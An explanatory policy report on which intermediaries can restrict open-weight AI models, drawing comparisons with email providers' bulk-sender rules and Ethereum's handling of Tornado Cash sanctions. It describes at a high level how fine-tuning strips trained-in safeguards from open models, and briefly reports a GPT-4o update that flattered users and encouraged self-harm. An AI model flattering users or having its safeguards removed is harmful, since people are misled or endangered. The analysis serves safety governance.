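# Where Control Concentrates in Open-Weight AI, and What Leverage It Gives Safety Policy

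## What does an open-weight model still depend on after its release?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run without going through the company that trained it. Well-known examples are DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, which write text and computer code; others make images or video. OpenAI and Anthropic instead sell access to their main models, GPT and Claude, and keep the files on machines they control.

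Most people reach an open-weight model through a company that stores the files, runs the model or builds it into a product. These intermediaries can monitor use and refuse service in ways that the developer no longer can, so people who worry about misuse have started to look to them. The share of activity that a few companies handle is easy to confuse with the amount of harm that a rule on those companies would prevent once people had found other routes.

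### What a developer publishes

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Running a trained model, which is called inference, also requires software. The software splits the user's text into short pieces called tokens, uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the part that splits the text), a full account of its architecture, and enough code to run it on any input.

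A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, under a licence that does not restrict use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that most models called "open source" do not meet this standard. Someone who has only the weights can run and change a model, but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Licences also differ. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) quotes the Open Source Initiative's test, which requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and to use it without asking permission. Kimi K3 fails that test for some businesses, and Moonshot describes the model only as "open weight".

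Changing a finished model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training on new examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and needs a lot of computing power. Another method needs less because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The most common kind is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a block of weights arranged in a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, or about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA represents the change as the product of two thin grids, such as 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The resulting file is small enough to share easily, but it does nothing without the model it was made for.

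### From the hub to the screen

An open-weight model can pass through several companies. In March 2026, for example, Cursor, which sells a programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2 that was built on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model.

Moonshot acted first, and it had the most power to refuse before it published anything. It could have kept the weights private or given people access gradually. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Z.ai, another Chinese developer, describes how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 gradually. Vetted security partners tested the model first, paying customers got access later, and Z.ai released the weights last.

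After a developer publishes a model, its licence is the only control it keeps. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires a company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. Services that only relay requests to someone else's machines are exempt, as are products with the model built into a particular feature. Moonshot can therefore still refuse a large host, but as a copyright owner it can enforce that refusal only if it knows who is using the model and can take them to court.

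An open-weight model also depends on a model hub, a site where people publish, find and download model files. Moonshot put Kimi K2.5 on a Hugging Face page with instructions for programmers, hosting services and apps on the user's own machine. A hub can decline to list a model, restrict who downloads it, or delete it.

Software then has to load the files. On a personal computer, this is a local runtime such as llama.cpp, which Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, credits with making language models usable on consumer hardware in 2023. Llama.cpp relied on quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model takes up less memory. Anyone with the weights can quantise them. The chip company Nvidia, for example, quantised the version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used when it investigated a break-in at its own systems in July 2026 (Brookings, *Why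 open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, 2026). Runtime developers could decline to support a new model, but they have little reason to. vLLM, which runs many models in data centres, supported Kimi K3 on the day the weights came out (*Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026). If developers did decline, others could add support, since the software is open source.

Hardware is harder to come by. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release (the files are available) from access (a person can actually use them). They calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even compressed, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost at least $200,000 upfront, not counting servers. K3 is much bigger, with files that take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted on release day. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it would take about twenty just to hold K3's weights. Those chips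 would cost about $500,000 at the $25,000 each that Solaiman and colleagues assume. By contrast, a model with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer.

Nearly everyone who uses a model the size of K3 needs a host, a company that runs the model and sells access to it. A user can instead rent machines from a cloud company and run the model there, but then depends on the cloud company. Hosts can identify their customers, limit how much each one uses, watch for misuse and close accounts. Many customers do not choose their host, because a router passes each request to one of several. A router can also drop a host or a customer. On the day K3's weights appeared, Willison found seven hosts offering it through one router, OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A customer turned away by one of these hosts could try the other six.

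Cursor wanted to modify its model as well as run it. It compared several candidates and chose Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of further training, first on a large body of computer code and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. According to a statement from Moonshot, which Willison reproduced, Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks AI's training and hosting platform under a commercial agreement. Cursor therefore also depended on Fireworks, which could have refused the work.

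At the last step, the product, Cursor decides who may have an account and what the model may do inside its tool. A phone app would also need the app store's approval. By this stage the origin of a model can be hard to see. Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi, and VentureBeat reported that a user discovered the connection by intercepting the tool's network traffic, which contained the model's name. Cursor then confirmed it, and one of its vice-presidents said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished one, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. This makes it harder to regulate along the chain, because a rule about a named model is of little use against a product that carries another name.

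### Why the developer cannot take it back

A developer can withdraw a faulty closed model more reliably than a faulty open-weight one. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI removed the faulty version from use by restoring the previous one, because every copy ran on machines it controlled. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have released a corrected version and asked people to switch. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and see no reliable way to stop people using and sharing copies that already exist.

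Hubs can make a model harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still get a copy if anyone has saved the files or posted them elsewhere.

The developer also cannot count on its safeguards after release. Some are separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of harm, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. Others are trained into the weights, so that the model refuses dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes does so by accident. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make them harder to remove. The most promising approach they describe is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because users cannot prompt a model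 to repeat what it never learned. However, a user can still supply the missing information along with the question.

Making safeguards harder to remove is of limited help, because only one person or team has to succeed. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people with no skill to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with their safeguards removed already exist. Size offers some protection, because the largest models take substantial computing power to modify or even to run. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

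They conclude that checks on customers and monitoring of use have to move to the platforms that distribute models and the companies that deploy them. This is hard to dispute as a description of who is left to do the job. It is weaker as an argument that they can do it well, because that depends on whether people have to go through them.

### Why control gathers again

Even though anyone may copy the weights, a company might still become unavoidable. The internet's engineers once hoped their own designs would prevent this, but those hopes often failed. Mark Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, published in December 2023 as RFC 9518 in the internet's series of technical documents, carefully explains why. It presents Nottingham's own view, not an official position. Nottingham reports starting the work optimistic about what standards could do and later losing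 that optimism.

Nottingham defines centralisation as a state in which one entity, or a small group, can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" the running or use of an internet function. The definition concerns who makes the decisions, which engineers can easily overlook. A company may spread its service over a thousand machines in ten countries, so that no single failure stops it, and still be the only one that decides how the service is run.

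Control tends to concentrate for several reasons. Some functions need a common point. For example, two people who want to chat need a way to find each other, which a third party normally provides. Large operators have lower costs, and they collect user data that helps them improve. They can also add features whenever they like, while a system with many independent operators has to wait for them to agree. It is also hard to predict which part of a system a few operators will come to control. People thought the early web was a decentralising force until a few very large sites grew on top of it. Efforts to remove control from one layer often move it to another, such as the software everyone uses or the body that governs it.

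In Nottingham's view, open standards may be necessary to prevent this, but they are not enough. The same goes for federation, a design in which many independent operators run their own servers that exchange messages, as with email. Federation lets people switch operators, but it does not make them switch or require operators to cooperate. XMPP, an open standard for chat, lets users of different services talk to each other, but many of the largest services built on it turned that feature off.

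Open-weight models fit this account only partly. Hubs help people find models, and hosts benefit from scale, especially when a model needs twenty expensive chips. But someone who has downloaded a small model can run it without either, even on a machine with no connection. Users of a chat network never had that option, because a chat service is worth little if the other services refuse to connect to it.

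Nottingham also allows that centralisation can be useful because a central point gives the public somewhere to impose rules it wants, such as content moderation. Without proper oversight, the same point is open to abuse. Safety policy for open-weight models relies on such points being used well.

### Telling concentration from leverage

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of all the market shares in per cent, and it runs from near 0, for a crowd of tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight:

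- Four firms with 25% each: 4 × 25² = 2,500.
- One firm with 85% and three with 5% each: 85² + 3 × 5² = 7,300.

The result depends on what one counts. Shares of downloads, of tokens produced and of revenue can give quite different pictures of the same industry. More importantly, the index records where people go now and is silent on where they would go if somebody stopped them. To judge whether an intermediary is a real chokepoint takes four tests:

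1. How much of the activity passes through it? Market shares and the HHI belong here.
2. What can it see? A hub can see which files an account downloads, and nothing of what happens afterwards. A host can be in a position to see every request and every answer.
3. Can it act on what it sees, by deleting a file, refusing a job or closing an account?
4. How costly is it to go round, in money, time, skill or quality lost?

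The second and third correspond to two powers that Nottingham attributes to unavoidable third parties, the power to observe behaviour and the power to shape or deny it. The fourth reverses one of Nottingham's recommendations. Nottingham favours easy switching because it keeps powerful providers in check, but easy switching weakens a safety rule, since a person with bad intentions can switch as easily as anyone else. Switching also has to be hard for that person in particular, who may be willing to go to far more trouble than the average customer.

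Suppose that a hub called Depot handles 90% of all model downloads and ten small sites handle 1% each, which gives an extreme HHI of 8,110. Depot keeps records, scans every file and can delete any of them, so it passes the first three tests. Each month 1,000 people download a certain safeguard-removed model that is small enough for a laptop, 900 of them from Depot. When Depot deletes the model, somebody who kept a copy posts it the same evening on one of the small sites, where it shows up in search results. Suppose 300 of the 900 give up and the other 600 spend five minutes finding the new link. Depot handles 90% of all downloads, but the deletion cuts this model's downloads by only 30%. The harm probably falls by less than 30%, because the people who give up are the ones who wanted the model least.

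## How did email become concentrated, and what could its largest providers enforce?

Depot, the imaginary hub, handled 90% of downloads but could prevent little. The largest email providers can enforce more with a smaller share. By most counts Google and Microsoft receive the mail for well under half of all domains, yet from 2024 they and Yahoo made organisations around the world change how they send it. Email was designed so that anyone could take part without relying on a particular company, and technically that is still true.

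### How a message finds its server

No central operator runs email. The owner of a domain name, the part of an address after the @ sign, chooses which server accepts its mail and publishes that choice in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory. This entry is called an MX ("mail exchanger") record.

*Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) describes how email is delivered. Suppose a bakery with its own server sends an invoice to a customer at a university. The bakery's mail program passes the message to the bakery's server, which looks up the MX record for the university's domain. The server then connects to the machine the record points to and hands over the message using a shared standard, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). The university's server puts the message in the customer's mailbox. The bakery doesn't need an account with the university's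 provider or a contract with anyone in between. *Centralization is about Control, not Protocols (Position Paper)* (2021) describes early email as a system in which any server could write to any other and expect the message to arrive.

The university's MX record can point to its own machine, to Google, to Microsoft, or to a filtering company that scans the mail and forwards what it doesn't block. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026) notes that different companies can run different stages, each with its own security policy. The university can also switch providers by editing the record. New mail then goes to the new provider, and everyone keeps their address. Someone with a gmail.com address cannot do this, because Google owns the domain.

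### Why small operators gave up

SMTP originally had no way to verify who sent a message. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe the early efforts to stop unwanted bulk mail, which grew from a nuisance into a serious problem for server operators in the mid-1990s, as businesses took up email. Operators first wrote filters that looked for suspicious words. Then volunteer organisations such as Spamhaus and SpamCop compiled blocklists, databases of internet addresses known for abuse, which any operator could use. Blocklists were crude and sometimes cut off a whole region or internet provider, but their criteria were fairly open, and a blocked sender could argue the case in public.

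From the mid-2000s, spammers sent their mail through botnets, large networks of hijacked home computers. Email providers responded with classifiers, programs that learn from examples to tell spam from ordinary mail. Classifiers improve with more examples, and the companies with the most mailboxes had the most examples. If a new scam reaches a million Gmail users and the first few hundred report it, Google can block it for the others, whereas a server with forty users may receive it only once.

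The spammers' machines were scattered, but research cited by Gamba and colleagues found that the spammers' income passed through a fairly small number of sales and payment operations. The researchers considered these operations the point most exposed to intervention, so the best place to stop spam may have been outside email.

Large providers came to judge a sender's record as well as the message. According to Yahoo's *FAQs*, a sender's reputation depends partly on the history of the sending address, the domain, the surrounding network and any links in the message. Spam reports from users can damage a good record, and a sudden jump in volume can look like a hijacked account. Yahoo has no whitelist, so no sender can get guaranteed delivery. A new sender who cannot get through fills in a form and waits for a review. This system suits an organisation that sends mail steadily over many years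 better than a family or small club, which sends too little to build much of a record.

Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for relatives, described the effect in a comment on Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, a 2026 article on the site RIPE Labs. Google usually marked Kamath's mail as spam, and Microsoft's Hotmail treated the server as blocklisted for no reason Kamath could find. Berezin replied that the list was almost certainly Microsoft's internal one, and that people who use Microsoft's removal form sometimes get no answer or only a canned reply. This is one person's experience, though Kamath adds that similar complaints appear constantly on a mailing list for mail operators.

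The operator of a mail server also has to patch it, publish several DNS records correctly, encrypt connections, and read automated reports to find out which messages failed. A company can avoid most of this work by paying Google or Microsoft to host its email, or by putting a filtering firm such as Proofpoint or Mimecast in front of its own server, but it then gives up some control over its incoming mail. *Heads in the Clouds* (2021), a study of universities, notes that a university that moves its email to a large provider may also outsource the decision about which messages reach its staff and students.

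Users gained a lot from the change. Gamba and colleagues report that inboxes at the major providers contain much less spam than in the mid-2000s. Over the same period, filtering decisions moved into private systems that give senders little explanation. The main industry forum, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), also restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings private. Gamba and colleagues do not settle whether cleaner inboxes required this loss of openness.

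### How much of email do two companies handle?

MX records are public, so anyone can count them. Liu and colleagues followed three sets of domains over several years. The first held 93,538 domains that stayed on the Alexa list of the top million websites from 2017 to 2021. Google's share of these domains rose from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%, while the share with their own mail server fell from 11.7% to 7.9%. More than a quarter of the self-hosted domains that switched went to Google or Microsoft.

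Berezin's count is more recent and uses Tranco, a later list of the top million domains, of which about 659,000 have MX records. On 18 July 2026, Google and Microsoft together received the mail for 38.6% of those. In *State of Email DNS 2026*, Rob (2026) examined 30.3 million domains of every kind and found that the two companies received the mail for 21.6%.

| Domains counted | Date | Number with MX records | Google | Microsoft |
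|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, on the Alexa list throughout 2017–2021 | June 2021 | 93,538 | 28.5% | 10.8% |
| Random .com | June 2021 | 580,537 | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| US government (.gov) | June 2021 | 3,496 | 9.6% | 32.1% |
| Popular, on the Tranco list | July 2026 | about 659,000 | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| All types | May 2026 | 30,277,589 | 12.0% | 9.6% |

The counts differ mostly because they include different domains. Popular websites tend to belong to established organisations, which buy email from Google or Microsoft. The average domain is more likely to belong to a small business that got its email from the company hosting its website. That is why GoDaddy, a web host, led the random .com sample with 29.0%. Rob's list even includes parked domains held for sale, and its eighth-largest "provider" is a company that manages such domains.

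A domain's MX record can carry the customer's own name and still lead to Google's machines, so Liu and colleagues also examined how each server identified itself when contacted, including its security certificate. In a random sample of 200 .com domains with distinct MX records, which they checked by hand, the records alone gave the right provider only 40% of the time. Berezin relies on the names in the records, so the fall in Google's share between the 2021 and 2026 rows is probably not a real decline. The same weakness affects Berezin's most striking finding, that the share of domains with their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in 2026. Some of those servers belong to filtering companies, and the data before 2022 come from the older Alexa list. Liu and colleagues also found a decline, but Berezin's percentages are likely too high.

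Resellers can also make a provider's share look smaller than it is. GoDaddy sells Microsoft's email service under its own MX records, and Rob calculates that including those domains would raise Microsoft's share from 9.6% to more than 14%.

Concentration also varies by country. In *From Diversity to Dominance*, a student project at the University of Amsterdam, Seijsener examined five European country domains in 2025. The five largest providers handled 29.1% of mail domains in Slovakia's zone and 70.1% in Estonia's. The largest provider in each country was a local company, although Microsoft was growing in all of them.

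The email market does not look like a monopoly on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Rob's market shares give a score of about 300 and Berezin's give less than 900, whereas four equal firms would score 2,500. From these scores alone, one would not expect any email company to be able to dictate terms.

Counting domains can understate a large provider's share of users, because gmail.com counts once however many people have an address there. If 99 small firms each had their own domain and five mailboxes at a local host, and gmail.com had 10,000 mailboxes, Google would have 1% of the domains but about 95% of the mailboxes. Counts of mailboxes are much rarer. *Dead Letters to Alice* (2016) tested email addresses that people had attached to public encryption keys, and found that Google, Microsoft and the German company United Internet ran at least 46% of the accounts that could still receive mail.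 That figure is ten years old, and people who publish encryption keys are hardly typical. It also doesn't measure each provider's share of messages, since some people get two hundred a day and others have abandoned their accounts.

### The rules for bulk senders

In October 2023, Google announced three requirements for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). These bulk senders would have to prove which domain their mail came from, let people unsubscribe from commercial mail with one click, and keep spam complaints below a set rate. Yahoo backed the plan and applied similar rules to mail sent to its own users.

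The first condition relied on three existing standards:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a public list of the internet addresses that may send mail for a domain.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature, which ties the message to a domain and reveals whether anyone altered it on the way.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects those checks to the "From" line that the reader sees, and tells the receiving server what to do with a message that fails.

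A fraudster can pass SPF with their own domain and still put a bank's domain in the "From" line. DMARC closes this gap by requiring the two domains to match. The domain's owner also chooses what receiving providers should do with mail that fails: take no action ("none"), send it to the spam folder ("quarantine") or refuse it ("reject"). Google, Yahoo and later Microsoft required bulk senders to publish a DMARC record, but accepted the "none" policy.

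Google and Yahoo began enforcement in February 2024 and tightened it in steps. Google at first delayed some offending mail and returned error codes to give senders time to fix the problem, then began rejecting a growing share of it. Penalties for missing DMARC records and one-click unsubscribe links came no earlier than June 2024, and Google stepped up enforcement again starting in November 2025.

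Under Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a domain that reaches the bulk-sender threshold on a single day remains a bulk sender permanently. Google tells these senders to always keep complaints below 0.3%, or 15 per 5,000 messages, and offers no help with delivery problems to those who exceed that rate. Yahoo declines to publish a volume threshold. It also counts forged mail when it assesses a domain, so companies have to deal with spammers who use their name.

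Microsoft followed a year later. *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) announced rules for mail to Microsoft's consumer addresses, such as outlook.com and hotmail.com. Microsoft began enforcing them on 5 May 2025 for domains sending more than 5,000 messages a day. It first sent failing mail to the junk folder and said it would later reject it. Microsoft's support page *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* now explains to senders why their messages bounced.

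Google's rules apply only to mail sent to personal Gmail accounts, and Microsoft's likewise cover only its consumer service. Google's rules do not protect the companies and universities that pay it to run email on their own domains, yet those customers make up nearly all of Google's share in the domain counts. The figures people usually cite for email's concentration therefore measure a different group of mailboxes from the one that gave Google its power over senders.

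### What changed, and who did the work

Many more domain owners published DMARC records. These had been rare before the surge; APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) describes a scan that found them on only 15.9 million of 280.3 million active domains. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* reports 2.32 million new adopters among 72.85 million domains between February and December 2024, more than double the pace of a year earlier. Red Sift sells DMARC services and has an interest in the trend, but Berezin's independent series also shows a jump when the rules arrived. SPF had less room to grow; *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found it on 56.5% of 12 million domains.

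Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024, according to Google figures cited in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. An earlier and milder rule, which required some form of authentication from every sender, had already cut such messages by 75%, according to Kumaran. These are large reductions in unauthenticated mail, but not necessarily in spam, because a spammer who registers a domain and sets up the three standards correctly is no longer counted and can keep sending. Gamba and colleagues describe the best-equipped criminals adapting to authentication and filtering by moving from bulk spam to targeted fraud.

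The vast majority of domains in the surge also stayed at "none", the minimum policy, according to dmarcian, another DMARC company. Berezin found 458,467 domains with a DMARC record in July 2026, of which 46.9% fully applied one of the two stricter policies, and that share was falling slightly. In a broader scan of 5.5 million domains in February 2026, DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* found a record on 30.4% and a stricter policy on 12.8%. Berezin's conclusion that "none" records protect nobody is fair for the many providers that wait for the domain owner's instruction. It goes a little too far for Gmail, since Google can penalise bulk mail with a mismatched "From" line whatever policy the owner chose.

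The United States got a stronger result from a smaller group in 2017, when it ordered its federal civilian agencies to adopt DMARC within a year and to move to "reject". *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months. The government had authority over its own agencies that Google lacks over a shop in another country. Still, the comparison suggests that senders went as far as the rule required, and Google and Yahoo had required only the first step.

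Senders had to do the work of complying, although they had no say in the requirements and the providers' users got the cleaner inboxes. Companies had to find every service that sent mail in their name, from the payroll system to the newsletter, and set up each one. In a survey by Mailgun, which sends email for businesses, 36.9% of senders were unfamiliar with the new requirements, although many low-volume senders had little to change. Kamath, with fewer than ten domains, was well below any threshold but still hesitated to adopt a stricter DMARC policy for fear that even less mail would arrive.

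### Why senders complied

A shop that wants to email a customer at gmail.com has to deliver the message to Google, because only Google accepts mail for that domain. Changing its software, email provider or country doesn't avoid this. To reach its Gmail customers by email without going through Google, the shop would have to persuade each of them to use another address. Google could also check every message automatically for compliance with the rule, and complying cost businesses little compared with losing those customers. If it had cost much more, some businesses might have moved to text messages or their own apps.

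So Google's leverage came from controlling access to recipients. It needed enough users whom senders had to reach and could not reach any other way, but it did not need to host most of the world's domains, or even most of its mailboxes.

A person who wants output from an open-weight model doesn't depend on any one provider in this way, because they can run the same weights on another host or, if the model is small, on their own computer. The nearest equivalent to the bulk sender is someone who needs an audience, such as a developer who wants thousands of people to find a modified model or a company that wants its app on people's phones. An intermediary that controls access to that audience can set terms for them, much as Google did for bulk senders.

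Spammers also need to get far more through than someone seeking a dangerous answer from an AI model. A spammer's business depends on volume, so a filter that stops nine messages in ten destroys most of it. The other person needs only one answer, and can still get it from the tenth host if nine refuse.

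## Where did control settle in blockchains and open social networks?

It is hard to stop someone who can turn to a tenth company after nine have refused. This was tested on a large scale on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that thousands of computers keep in identical copies and extend one block of transactions at a time. Its users hold and send a currency called ether (ETH). In August 2022 the US government imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that nobody could switch off. By November, companies involved in about half of all new blocks were refusing its transactions. The rest of the network still processed them, typically within a minute, but most of the program's users left.

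### How a payment gets into a block

Suppose Ana wants to send Ben 1 ETH. Since September 2022, the payment has usually travelled like this:

1. Ana's wallet app signs the payment and passes it to the network, either through Ana's own computer or through an access service such as Infura.
2. The payment joins the mempool, a public waiting area for transactions.
3. A builder, a company that specialises in assembling blocks, picks transactions from the mempool and from private customers. It arranges them to earn as much as possible, since traders will pay to get ahead of one another.
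4. The builder sends the block to a relay. The relay checks it and tells the next proposer who built it and how much it pays, but hides the contents.
5. About every twelve seconds, the network picks a proposer at random from its validators, who have each locked up 32 ETH as a deposit. The proposer usually takes the best-paying block, though it can also build its own.
6. The other validators check that the block follows the rules and vote for it. Ben now has the money.

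Until September 2022, Ethereum miners both built and proposed blocks. They competed with computing power, usually in pools that shared the income. Ethereum's developers wanted to separate building from proposing so that a small validator could earn as much as an expert one.

*Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) counted who did each job in the 443,831 blocks of the new system's first two months. The last row of the table comes from *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026), which proposes a way to make excluding transactions costly.

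| Role | Largest operators | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining pool | Ethermine | 22% of computing power | Before September 2022 |
| Proposer | Lido, which pools many people's deposits | 26.8% of blocks | September–November 2022 |
| Builder | Flashbots | 22.2% of blocks | September–November 2022 |
| Relay | Flashbots | 46.0% of blocks | September–November 2022 |
| Builder | Two companies together | More than 80% of blocks | 2024 and 2025 |

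Many proposers still built their own blocks in 2022. Among the blocks that did pass through a relay, Flashbots handled 79%.

Block building later became much more concentrated. If two builders make 80% of blocks, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is at least 2 × 40² = 3,200, compared with less than 900 for email based on Berezin's figures. Under the new design, small validators no longer had to build blocks, which they did badly, but a few builders took over the work, much as Nottingham had warned.

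Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar, have more direct control. An issuer can write a blocking function into the program that tracks its token. A blocked account can still send a transaction, and a builder can still include it in a block, but the tokens do not move. Between January and mid-November 2022, Tether blocked 556 accounts from using its token, USDT, and Circle blocked 87 from using USDC, according to Wahrstätter and colleagues.

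### Why the sanctions on Tornado Cash caused only a delay

Anyone who knows Ana's Ethereum address can look up every payment she has made from it. Tornado Cash lets her move money to a new address without a visible link to the old one. She deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 ETH, in a shared pool, along with a code derived from a secret. Later she proves mathematically that she knows the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which, and the pool pays out to the new address. If 1,000 people have made deposits, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of matching a withdrawal to the right one, but if only one person has, the match is certain.

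This is useful both to people who want to keep their finances private and to thieves. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, alleging that it had been used to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. The developers could not have shut it down, because in 2020 they had given up the power to change the pools.

It was debatable whether the law required the companies that assemble blocks to act, but many companies at every stage between the user and the ledger did so anyway. The program's website went offline, and its code disappeared from GitHub for a time. Circle froze all the USDC in the pools. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports that major wallets disabled access or displayed warnings.

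Before the sanctions, Ethermine produced about 203 blocks a day containing Tornado Cash transactions. Afterward it produced about 21, a drop of almost 90%. The other large mining pools produced 50% to 65% fewer, so falling demand explains only part of Ethermine's drop.

After Ethereum's system changed in September 2022, Flashbots mattered most. Its relay passed on no blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions. This was the main reason that filtering companies made at least 46% of blocks over two months, by Wahrstätter and colleagues' estimate. As of 14 October 2022, filtering relays had handled more than 51% of the previous day's blocks, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Over 51% of blocks validated on the Ethereum chain are censored*.

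The filters also missed some sanctioned transactions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay that promised to comply let some through, although far fewer than the other relays did. When OFAC added new addresses on 8 November 2022, Flashbots took two days to update its list.

Even perfect filters at these companies would not have stopped the transactions. Validators vote for any block that follows the ledger's rules, including one with contents they would have left out themselves. A sanctioned transaction therefore only has to wait until a company that doesn't filter makes a block. If filtering companies make a share *f* of all blocks, the average wait is 1/(1 − *f*) blocks:

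- At 50%, it is 2 blocks, or 24 seconds.
- At 80%, it is 5 blocks, or a minute.
- At 99%, it is 100 blocks, or 20 minutes.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the figure for 80% on a call ten days after the sanctions, according to Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?*.

In November 2022, Tornado Cash transactions waited 29.3 seconds on average, while ordinary transactions that paid similar fees and ended up in the same blocks waited 8.7 seconds. The Tornado Cash average had risen from 15.8 seconds in August, but the rise alone is weak evidence because Ethereum had changed its whole system in between. *SoK* (2022), a survey of ways to limit the profits from reordering transactions, also concludes that the sanctions delayed transactions but did not exclude them. A delay of twenty seconds matters little for Tornado Cash, which has no deadlines, though it could ruin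 a trade.

Validators could have gone beyond filtering their own blocks by refusing to vote for anyone else's block that contained a sanctioned transaction. If more than half of them had done this, no such block could have entered the ledger, and Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that no system of this type can withstand such a majority. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, reports no attempt by validators to block transactions this way. The builders' market share was a poor guide to their power, because builders of 99% of blocks could make a user wait twenty minutes, while validators with just over half the votes could have shut the user out completely.

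Brownworth and colleagues also tracked how builders behaved during a legal challenge to the sanctions. Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury in September 2022, and over the following year the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions tended to rise. A court upheld the sanctions on 17 August 2023, and by the end of that month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun to leave the transactions out. Some large builders had apparently been waiting to learn whether the law applied to them.

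Titan Builder was the only large builder at the time that still included Tornado Cash transactions in any number. It made 10.6% of all blocks, so by the formula above, the wait was just under two minutes. Brownworth and colleagues call this situation precarious, and it did depend heavily on one company's decision. But if Titan had stopped too, small builders and proposers who build their own blocks could still have included the transactions, though more slowly.

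They also found that blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned 15% to 23% less in priority fees, and inferred that the builders who included them were motivated by philosophy, not money. The evidence doesn't establish that, because a builder who never installed a filter would include these transactions by default, whatever their philosophy.

### Why most users left anyway

Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals fell from 16,347 in July 2022, before the sanctions, to 1,630 in October, according to Wahrstätter and colleagues. Brownworth and colleagues, who followed Ethereum until December 2023, found that average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307. Cristodaro and colleagues studied three blockchains up to June 2025, including two with weaker ties to the United States, and found that Tornado Cash activity on each had dropped by more than 90% within a month of the sanctions.

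A half-minute wait cannot explain this. Without the website, users had to use the program directly, which many probably couldn't do. Americans who used it also risked breaking the law. Because the privacy depended on having many users, each person who left made the program less useful to the rest.

The two later studies disagree about how much money remained. Brownworth and colleagues report that every Ethereum pool except the largest came to hold more than it had before the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues say that the Ethereum pools, which had held over 200,000 ETH, lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months, and that balances kept falling in 2025.

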